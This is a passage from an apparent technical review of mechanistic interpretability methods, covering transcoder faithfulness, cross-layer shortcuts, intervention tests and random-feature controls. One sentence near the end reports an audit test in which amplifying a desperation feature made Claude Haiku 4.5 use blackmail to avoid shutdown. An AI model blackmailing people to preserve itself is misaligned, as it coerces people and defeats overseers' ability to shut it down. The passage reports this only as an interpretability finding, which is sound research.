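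This kind of selection does little to weaken a claim that a mechanism exists, because a mechanism found by studying only prompts with readable graphs has still been found. Researchers who can choose among many graphs and many ways of grouping features run some risk of seeing a pattern that isn't there. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions. Hanna and colleagues also found features for Texas when they traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a different model with a different CLT. Their result makes it less likely that the original finding was an accident, but they used the same prompt, which they already knew gave a readable graph.

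Selection is a much bigger problem for claims about what models usually do. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts and can read the graphs for 25, and 20 of these show the model planning ahead. The rate among readable graphs is 80 percent, but the rate among all 100 prompts could be anything from 20 to 95 percent, because nobody knows what happened in the other 75. The unreadable prompts are also unlikely to resemble the readable ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method fails on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens and on prompts that involve long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names, or answers copied from earlier in the text. If simple mechanisms are easier to read, published graphs will make the network look simpler than it is.

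Claims that a mechanism is absent are weaker still. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned using features that the CLT lacked, and the graphs don't show which. When Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, it gave an answer, but the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The answer looks very much like a guess, but Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out some computation they couldn't see.

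## Can a replacement match the outputs by a different mechanism?

An attribution graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong computation, because a transcoder can match the network's outputs through different steps. Olah describes SAEs as modelling representation and transcoders as modelling computation, and worries that the transcoder's steps may behave differently from the network's on other inputs.

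Matching the network layer by layer reduces this risk, but Olah constructed a simple case in which even a transcoder for a single layer has this problem. Olah published it in an informal note in August 2025 and asks readers to treat the note's results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

### Memorizing an input that the layer did not memorize

The layer in Olah's toy model computes absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

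$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer easily finds the right solution, with one feature for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values.

Olah then repeated one particular input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, many times in the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

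$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ as an example. On the input $p$, the product $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes exactly $p$, which is the correct answer. The transcoder has handled $p$ with one active feature instead of three. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. Nothing in the original layer corresponds to it, since the layer treats every coordinate separately and $p$ like any other input. (If the layer had memorized $p$ itself, the datapoint feature would be a correct description. Real language models very likely do memorize some of their training data.)

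A transcoder will learn such a feature only if its training data contains a repeated point and its training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. Each time $p$ occurs, the feature avoids the penalty on two active features, so the total reduction in penalty is proportional to the penalty's strength multiplied by the frequency of $p$. In one run, a datapoint feature appeared even though $p$ made up only 5 percent of the data.

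The ordinary features also changed, so that they were no longer active on $p$. In a simple version of this, the feature for $x_1$ might read $x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2$, with the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ following the same pattern. Restricted to the first three coordinates, this transcoder still gives the right output on $(1,0,0)$. On $p$, the three features are zero and the datapoint feature produces the output. But on $(1,1,0)$ the transcoder returns $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, while the layer returns $(1,1,0)$. If coordinates are rarely active together, such inputs are rare in training and the mistake barely raises the average error.

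### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. At $p$, again for the first three coordinates and with $\lambda = 1$, the layer and the datapoint feature have these Jacobians:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

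The outputs at $p$ are identical, but a small increase in $x_2$ changes only $y_2$ in the layer and all three outputs in the transcoder. The reconstruction error is zero, while the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6.

There is a more general reason to compare Jacobians. The obvious place to look for a layer's mechanism is its weights, but the same mechanism can have many different sets of weights. For example, one can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons,

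$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{\text{out}}\,\big(w_i^{\text{in}}\big)^{\!\top}$$

and neither change affects it. Across many inputs, it also contains information about which neurons are active together.

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. Calculating both matrices in full for every input would be extremely expensive, but multiplying them by random vectors $v$ gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant $K$:

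$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\big\|_2^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three coordinates of $p$ remained slightly distorted.

Training can also lower this penalty without correcting the mechanism. A feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ has an activation of only 0.1 at $x = 1$ but a slope of 100, so a transcoder can use features like this to adjust its slopes while barely changing its outputs. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. A sparsity penalty that roughly counts active features helps, because it penalizes weak activations relatively more.

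Matching a layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the layer uses superposition. Suppose one active concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. Olah would expect the true Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones caused by interference from sharing the neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce this interference too.

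A transcoder probably couldn't match the original layer's Jacobian. Each active feature adds a single product of two vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian, so a transcoder with 60 active features can match at most 60 independent directions. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out this limit and reports measurements on the 18-layer research model. Larger transcoders seemed to match the original layer's Jacobian less well than smaller ones, even though they usually reconstruct its outputs better, so the gap in outputs can shrink while the gap in Jacobians grows. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians, almost all of it from features that resemble single neurons.

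A transcoder may capture the network's true mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. Olah treats this as a separate concern from unfaithfulness, because it makes the network harder to understand without misleading anyone. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. Anthropic's transcoders split addition into features for individual cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation could handle many sums. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues say the case-by-case account is accurate in some sense but misses key structure in the model.

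### How a two-step circuit became one step

A cross-layer transcoder has far more freedom than a transcoder for one layer. Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew its mechanism. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes the logical expression $(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$, which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

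The first layer compares the members of each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The network outputs 1 only when both pairs differ. The residual stream keeps all nine values in separate directions, so the connection between the layers is easy to cut. When Lange and colleagues cut it, the network stopped working, so the intermediate values are part of the mechanism.

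They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features at each layer. Under enough pressure for sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. In a diagram of this CLT, the answer comes straight from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does.

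It is easy to write a shortcut of this kind by hand. A simplified version, which supplies only the final answer, is

$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ the first term is 1 and the others are 0. Each term responds to one of the four true inputs, and none of them uses $e$ to $h$. Near this input, $i$ and $i'$ both reduce to $a-b+c-d-3$, so their slopes with respect to the inputs also agree. Comparing Jacobians over both layers at once would not reveal the missing step, but comparing them for the second layer alone would, because the original neuron responds to $e$ and the shortcut doesn't.

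### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The CLT's preference for the shortcut follows from the way its training charges for activity. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with activation $a_i$ costs $\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$, where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ strings together its decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of length 1, the combined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. With $c\,a_i = 1$, the costs (leaving out the overall factor $\lambda$) are

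$$\text{one feature writing to } N \text{ layers: } \tanh\big(\sqrt{N}\big), \qquad N \text{ features writing to one layer each: } N\tanh(1)$$

| Layers written to | One feature | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

Writing to eight more layers raises the penalty on an active feature by less than a third, while activating another feature adds 0.76, as much as the first. For a strongly active feature, the penalty function has levelled off, so extra decoders add almost nothing. In a TopK CLT, which limits the number of active features directly, extra decoders add no penalty.

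Such shortcuts can require a large dictionary, because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one for the same task. The handmade shortcut uses four features to do the work of one neuron, and with ten XORs instead of two, it would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the dictionary has room for all of them, the penalty would still stay low, because the penalty depends on activity and only one of those features would be active at a time.

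For real language, the numbers would soon become impossibly large, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this may force a CLT to keep intermediate steps. A CLT with limited capacity would presumably take shortcuts mainly for common combinations, much as Olah's transcoder memorized the one point that was repeated.

### The benefit of shorter chains

Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged the risk when they introduced their circuit-tracing method, but thought it worth taking. Following a chain like the seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph takes time and adds little. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges the repeats automatically, so researchers don't have to group similar features afterwards.

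The merging also protects against broken chains. If a per-layer dictionary lacks one feature in a chain, a researcher can't trace the chain any further back. If each of seven necessary features had a 90 percent chance of being in the dictionary, the complete chain would be there 48 percent of the time, whereas a CLT that represents the chain with one feature would have it 90 percent of the time.

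Merging several layers is harmless when they strengthen the same signal, as if they were one large MLP. Lange and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which a later layer turns an earlier layer's result into something else. They suggest checking whether the intermediate result lies in a largely different direction from the final one, which would mean the network is taking separate steps. They also suggest cutting the connection between the layers, which should leave the behaviour intact if the layers were only strengthening the same signal.

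In the Copenhagen prompt, the seven Copenhagen features look like simple reinforcement. Their exchange with the Denmark features, which the CLT's graph leaves out, involves a second concept and looks more like separate steps.

### The shift towards early layers

If training favours shortcuts, features should be concentrated in the early layers, because features there can write to more of the later layers. Lange and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a closely matched way had roughly the same number in every layer, so the activations don't seem to cause the CLT's imbalance.

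They also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, including memorized texts, prompts they wrote, and sentences from the web. With per-layer transcoders, features at all depths contributed to the most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but an entirely faithful CLT might produce similar ones. If a signal persists through ten layers, a CLT is supposed to represent it once, where it first appears. The edges leaving a CLT feature also combine its effects through every layer it writes to, so an early feature's edges include contributions that reach the residual stream much later. Another weakness of the Gemma comparison is that the two kinds of transcoder came from different research groups.

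The explanation based on how decoders are penalized is also less certain than the shift itself. Lange and colleagues proposed penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers would be penalized about as much as nine features, but they had not yet trained a CLT this way. A researcher who tried a similar change on CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, reported online that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. This is only one informal result, but if it replicates, the shift must have some other cause as well.

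Shabalin and Piotrowski studied open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, measuring the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to later layers. The more a feature resembled a neuron in the layer it read from, the smaller this share was, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. For features that resembled no neuron, the share was typically above 80 percent. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that correctly summarized the work of many neurons in several layers would not resemble any single neuron either.

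### Two accounts of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can change the whole account of how a model produced its output. Lange and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B part of the MIT License, a common open-source software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost 100 percent probability.

In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features produce this result. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another. The licence context helps select the word, partly through direct connections that may reflect memorization, and ordinary grammar determines its form. On this account, the model combines general knowledge of English with a small memorized correction.

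The CLT graph also had features for "sell", but these got their input mainly from features in the first two layers that identified particular tokens or were active on all text. Lange and colleagues could not find a counterpart to the group for lists of verbs. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorized the licence and was looking up the next word.

They then checked that the verb features were not specific to the licence. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence the researchers invented, suppressing them moved the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing".

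These tests are good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's output and are not part of a memorized licence. The CLT therefore left out something that influences the output. The tests are weaker evidence for the rest of the per-layer account, because a direction can influence a prediction without being a step that the network normally takes. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right about the memorization and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the network doesn't take.

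When a reader suggested online that this particular CLT had simply missed a feature, Lange replied that such omissions are systematic because the training objective encourages them. Lange may be right, but one example can't show how common these omissions are.

### Does a different mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Another reader raised the more basic objection that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. By this reasoning, Lange and colleagues should have found an input outside the XOR model's training set on which the CLT and the original network disagree.

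The formulas for $i$ and $i'$ agree on all 16 training inputs and on every other combination of values between −1 and 1, but they can disagree outside that range. On $(1.5,\,-1.5,\,0,\,0)$, for instance, the original network gives 1 and the handmade shortcut gives 0. A test on new inputs would miss this difference if all their values were between −1 and 1.

There is evidence that simplified models diverge from real networks on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examined a different type of simplification, such as keeping only the strongest components of the vectors that attention heads compare. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar data. On new kinds of data, such as unseen programming languages, they matched the originals less well and often performed worse.

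*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active SAE or transcoder features before and after a sentence was reworded. With Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, replacing one word with a synonym kept about 14 or 15 of them in the top 20, and a full paraphrase kept 9 or 10. This doesn't prove that the transcoders were at fault, because rewording also changes the original network's activations. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token after 21 percent of the one-word replacements.

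Ladner and Althoff also measured the error directly, by searching near each sentence's activations for the points where the reconstruction was worst. In GPT-2, the largest errors they found increased in later layers. Some of those points may be mixtures of activations that no actual sentence produces.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing on the most informative new inputs, those where the proposed mechanism should still work but rival explanations fail. The invented licence is fairly close to such an input, since Gemma could not have memorized it.

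Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. One program might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. They would give the same output for every input, including ones nobody had tried, but a researcher who described one as the other would still be wrong about how it works. Lange argues that the purpose of a CLT is to teach people how the original network solved the task, rather than to achieve perfect reconstruction.

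This reply is convincing for anyone who wants to know whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up. The objection is stronger if the only goal is to predict outputs. But researchers also use circuits to predict the effect of changing something inside the network, and a replacement with a different mechanism can get that effect wrong even on a familiar input. On $(1,-1,1,-1)$, setting $e$ to zero changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0. The shortcut never uses $e$, so its answer stays at 1.

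## What do interventions on the original network confirm?

Researchers test attribution graphs of language models with interventions like the one in the XOR example. They change a feature's contribution inside the original network and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. But some of the predicted effects follow from the set-up alone, so it matters which effects researchers count as confirmation.

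### Changing a feature inside the network

The original network has no CLT features to switch off. A researcher can only change the vectors that a feature contributes to the MLP outputs. Suppose feature A has an activation of $a$ on the prompt, and the researcher wants to see what happens at $a'$. If $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output at layer $\ell$, the altered output is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a'-a)\,W_{\text{dec},A}^{\to\ell}$$

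The rest of $y^{\ell}$ stays the same, including whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, adding its vectors while the network runs counts some effects twice. If a researcher adds the vectors at layers 2 and 3, layer 3 changes once because of the addition and again because its own MLP responds to the change in layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs in that range in advance, and hold the MLPs at those values. After that range, the original MLPs run normally and respond to whatever reaches them. The attention patterns stay as they were on the unaltered prompt.

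Another method, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but the CLT supplies those effects, so the method partly tests the CLT against itself. Errors also build up because the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

### Which links does the experiment test?

Take a graph in which A excites B, B excites C, and C makes the output more likely. Say that A is in layer 1, B in layer 5 and C in layer 9, and that the researcher suppresses A with constrained patching in layers 1 to 4. B isn't a part of the network either, so the researcher measures it by applying the CLT's encoder to the network's residual stream at layer 5. If normalization also stays fixed, B's preactivation changes by

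$$\Delta h_B = \left(\frac{a'}{a}-1\right)E_{A\to B}$$

where $E_{A\to B}$ is the edge from A to B in the graph. Suppose B's preactivation is 5, of which A contributes 3. Setting A to the negative of its normal value subtracts 6, which leaves −1, and B switches off.

This result agrees with the graph, but it was almost certain to. The experiment uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and attention patterns as the graph's edge, and it fixes all the MLPs that might have interfered. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a direct effect like this is nearly forced, and that it is guaranteed if the range extends to B's layer.

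The intervention tests the graph only from layer 5 onward, where the original MLPs process the altered stream. If the graph is right about how they use the altered part, C should fall and the output should become less likely. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways this prediction can fail: mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh a direct effect, or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the network. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on the CLT's encoder.

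A fall in C still doesn't show that the influence went through B, because A's vectors remain in the stream and later layers may respond to them directly. To test B, a researcher has to change B itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced the Texas features with California ones and got "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce the specific effects they found in their other tests on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku produce something other than a capital.

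Tests on late features provide less evidence, because if a feature's decoder vector directly promotes "Austin" and the intervention range extends almost to the last layer, suppressing the feature will almost certainly make "Austin" less likely.

### How well graphs predict interventions overall

Case studies test a few hand-picked links. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off every feature in each graph one at a time, and measured how much the features downstream changed. They applied each change in the feature's own layer and the next two. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching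 it off better than its direct edges or activation did.

The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs aren't arbitrary, but it is less impressive than it looks. Some downstream features are so close to the altered layers that the direct effect on them is nearly forced. The comparison also uses absolute values, so a link would count in the graph's favour even if the graph had its sign wrong. And a graph can rank effects roughly correctly while getting their sizes very wrong. When Mazur and colleagues made a similar comparison in the image generator FLUX.1, predicted and actual effects rose together, but pairs with similar predictions could differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more.

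Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token in the local replacement model and in the original network, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If $d$ is the change in the original network, $\hat{d}$ the change in the replacement, and $\rho$ the ratio of their lengths, then

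$$\frac{\|\hat{d}-d\|^2}{\|d\|^2} = 1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos\theta$$

With equal lengths ($\rho = 1$) and a cosine of 0.8, this gives exactly 0.4. So after one layer, the replacement's response seems about the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the true response.

The discrepancies grow substantially over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in size. In the original network, the normalization denominator grows with the residual stream vector, which limits the change. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy, so the errors in direction aren't unique to CLTs.

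With larger dictionaries, the predicted effects of interventions were slightly less accurate in direction and had larger errors in size, even though these dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better. This fits the previous section's finding that larger transcoders seemed to match a layer's Jacobian less well. Researchers therefore can't assume that lower reconstruction error means better predictions about interventions. The growth of the errors across layers is also a reason to trust a single link between neighbouring layers more than a long chain of links.

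### Groups, layers and negative strengths

Many case studies succeed even though the detailed predictions are this rough, partly because case studies are much less demanding tests. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the layers that give the largest effect, and push the features well beyond zero. Ameisen and colleagues have a reason for each choice, but all three make a positive result easier to get.

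Researchers group features because a single feature often represents only part of a concept. Haiku completes twelve of their prompts with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. In the acronym example, where the model has to produce "DAG", the group for a second letter A contained only one feature. Setting it to the negative of its normal value barely changed the answer, but an intervention five times as strong did change it. The group for a first letter D had six features. The drawback of grouping is that testing six features together can't show that all six belong in the group, because two of them might produce the whole effect.

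Constrained patching requires choosing a range of layers. A range that is too short leaves out some of the layers the features write to, while one that is too long fixes layers that should respond. For the word "Analytics" in the acronym prompt, the graph implied that the effect should level off before layer 13, where the features for the answer's letters begin, and then shrink as the range covered them. A sweep over layers can test such a prediction. But in the case studies, the researchers also used the sweep to select the range with the largest effect on the output, which inflates the result. If 17 possible ranges gave independent random effects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.8. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the real inflation is presumably smaller. Choosing the range on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another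 would avoid this inflation.

Interventions with negative strengths are harder to judge. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so researchers set it to the negative of its normal value, or further below zero. Likewise, they often activate an inactive feature much more strongly than normal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph and that the interventions capture those roles incompletely. For example, suppose the network represents Texas with a strength of 10, of which the known features account for 6 and the reconstruction error for 4. Setting the features to zero leaves 4, which may be enough for the network to still answer "Austin", while setting them to their negatives leaves −2.

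This is plausible, but CLT features never have negative activations on ordinary text, so a response to pushing a feature below zero doesn't show that its normal activation causes the normal answer. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections when they replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state, and they suggest that the features for such places fit less naturally into the circuit. But a strong enough push might produce almost any answer. To test this, researchers need to push equally hard on features that shouldn't produce the answer.

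### Would other features have done the same?

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran this control at scale on Gemma 2 2B. Their program groups a graph's features by how they respond to a few related prompts. To change the answer from one state capital to another, they suppressed the groups from the first state's graph and amplified those from the second. They left attention free to change, which makes the test harder than Anthropic's. Each random set had the same number of features in each layer, but these came from outside the labelled groups.

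| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups succeed | Random features succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control for the capitals experiment intervened on the most influential features in the graphs, with the same total influence as the labelled groups, and succeeded on only 4.2 percent of pairs. So neither the strength of the intervention nor a high influence score explains the result.

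A pair counts as a success if at least one setting worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups and searched for a good strength, while the random control got three draws with a similar search. The difference is far too large to come from a few extra attempts. However, some combinations amplify features that directly promote the new answer, so success with those provides little evidence about the intermediate steps.

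In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't steer the model towards any particular alternative. Many published tests show that inhibiting a group of features makes the expected answer less likely. That is weak evidence unless random features of the same number and strength have a smaller effect. Redirecting the model to a specific new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by chance.

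### Rhymes in small models

A claim about where an effect occurs also needs a control. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break before the second line. They then suppressed these features and injected one for "green", testing one token at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word, which they took as evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes.

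In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried a similar intervention on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using several public CLTs. In all seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, the effect was again concentrated at a single token, but in six of them this was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and in the other it was the second-to-last. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

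Jacopin then injected random features in three of the combinations. These also mostly had their strongest effect at the last token. This makes sense because a vector added there acts directly on the next prediction, whereas one added earlier must pass through attention. The real features differed from the random ones in the size of their effect. In the two combinations where steering worked well, the chosen feature raised its target word to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised the word it promoted most above 0.003. In the remaining combination, the chosen feature's advantage was only fourfold.

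The results also depended heavily on choices that papers often don't report. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one case, choosing a different feature for the same rhyme changed the effect from a 3.5-fold increase in the target word's probability to a 33,860-fold increase. Even after the larger increase, the probability was only 0.009, so a ratio can make an effect seem much larger than it is.

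Jacopin also let the models write the whole last line, to give them something to plan, and steered at the line break before it. With one CLT for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38. After Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the injected word itself, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

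A negative result like this might only mean that the researcher picked the wrong features, so Jacopin also ran a test without a transcoder. The test used two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which gave them different rhymes. Jacopin copied Gemma's entire internal state at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. Only 11 of 1,260 new lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance.

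None of this refutes the finding about Haiku, a much larger model, and Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition. In 2026 work that Jacopin discusses, Hanna and Ameisen report that planning gets stronger with model size. If anything, the random control makes the Haiku result harder to dismiss, because a generic effect would probably appear at the last token, and Haiku's appeared at the line break. But only Anthropic can run that control on Haiku, because the model and its CLT are proprietary.

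### What a successful intervention licenses

A successful intervention shows that changing a specific direction by a specific amount in specific layers has a particular effect on the original network for the prompts tested. With good controls, it also shows that the effect is specific to that direction. These findings hold even if the CLT is unfaithful elsewhere, because they are about the original network.

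A successful intervention doesn't show that the diagram includes everything that matters, because very different diagrams can pass the same test about equally well. Birardi and Paulo compared two groupings of the Dallas graph, one with 21 features selected by a person and one with 458 grouped by their program. They used each to redirect prompts about the other 49 states to "Austin". The human grouping succeeded for 38 states and the automatic one for 40. Frozen attention can also hide a real effect. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues could change Haiku's answer by activating the features for a correct answer on another option, but when they froze attention, the answer stayed the same.

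The result may not carry over to other prompts either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined methods that measure how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The estimates varied considerably between inputs of the same kind, and the circuits derived from them were unstable. Attribution graphs are a different method, but the finding is a good reason to report how many prompts a test covered and how much the effect varied.

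A successful intervention also doesn't show that a feature's label is exact. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, describes two CLT features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active when the model has to name the colour of grass, but inhibiting only one of them changes the answer, from "Green" to "Red". The other is connected to features for colour codes in software. Inhibiting it had no effect on the question about grass, but when the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

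The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the effective feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, which are the usual basis for labels. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers also amplified several features related to desperation in a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and only one of the features made it do so.

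## Can the gap be closed, or avoided by studying neurons directly?

Interventions can confirm parts of a circuit diagram, but they don't make the replacement model more complete. Some researchers have tried to shrink the gap by training larger dictionaries, or by adjusting the network so it runs better with an SAE in place. In 2026 several groups argued for going back to studying the network's own neurons.

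### Larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but each further reduction requires a much larger increase in size. According to OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4, an SAE with 16 million features (128 active per token) has an error of 23 percent, and enlarging the dictionary could remove only about 5 percentage points of it. This removable part falls in proportion to $n^{-0.22}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Halving it would take a dictionary 23 times as large, with about 370 million features, and the total error would still be about 20 percent.

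It is also unclear how many of the extra features in a larger dictionary belong to the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point. When the dictionary grew from about 32,000 features to 1 million, the number of matched features rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, and their share of all feature activations fell from 30 percent to 14 percent.

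Features that fail to reappear may still be real. If a layer had 100 million rare features and each training run found a random 1 million, two runs would share only about 10,000, even though every feature was real. But any one transcoder would then contain a small and rather accidental sample of the network's features, and a circuit diagram built from it would be partly accidental too.

### Adjusting the network to fit its SAE

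Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE alone and changed the network around it. They spliced in a finished SAE and trained small corrections to the network's weights, so that its predictions came as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the original network without the SAE. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the corrected version computes

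$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0x + ABx$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide, so together they have few entries. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-64 correction adds 512,000 entries to the original 16 million.

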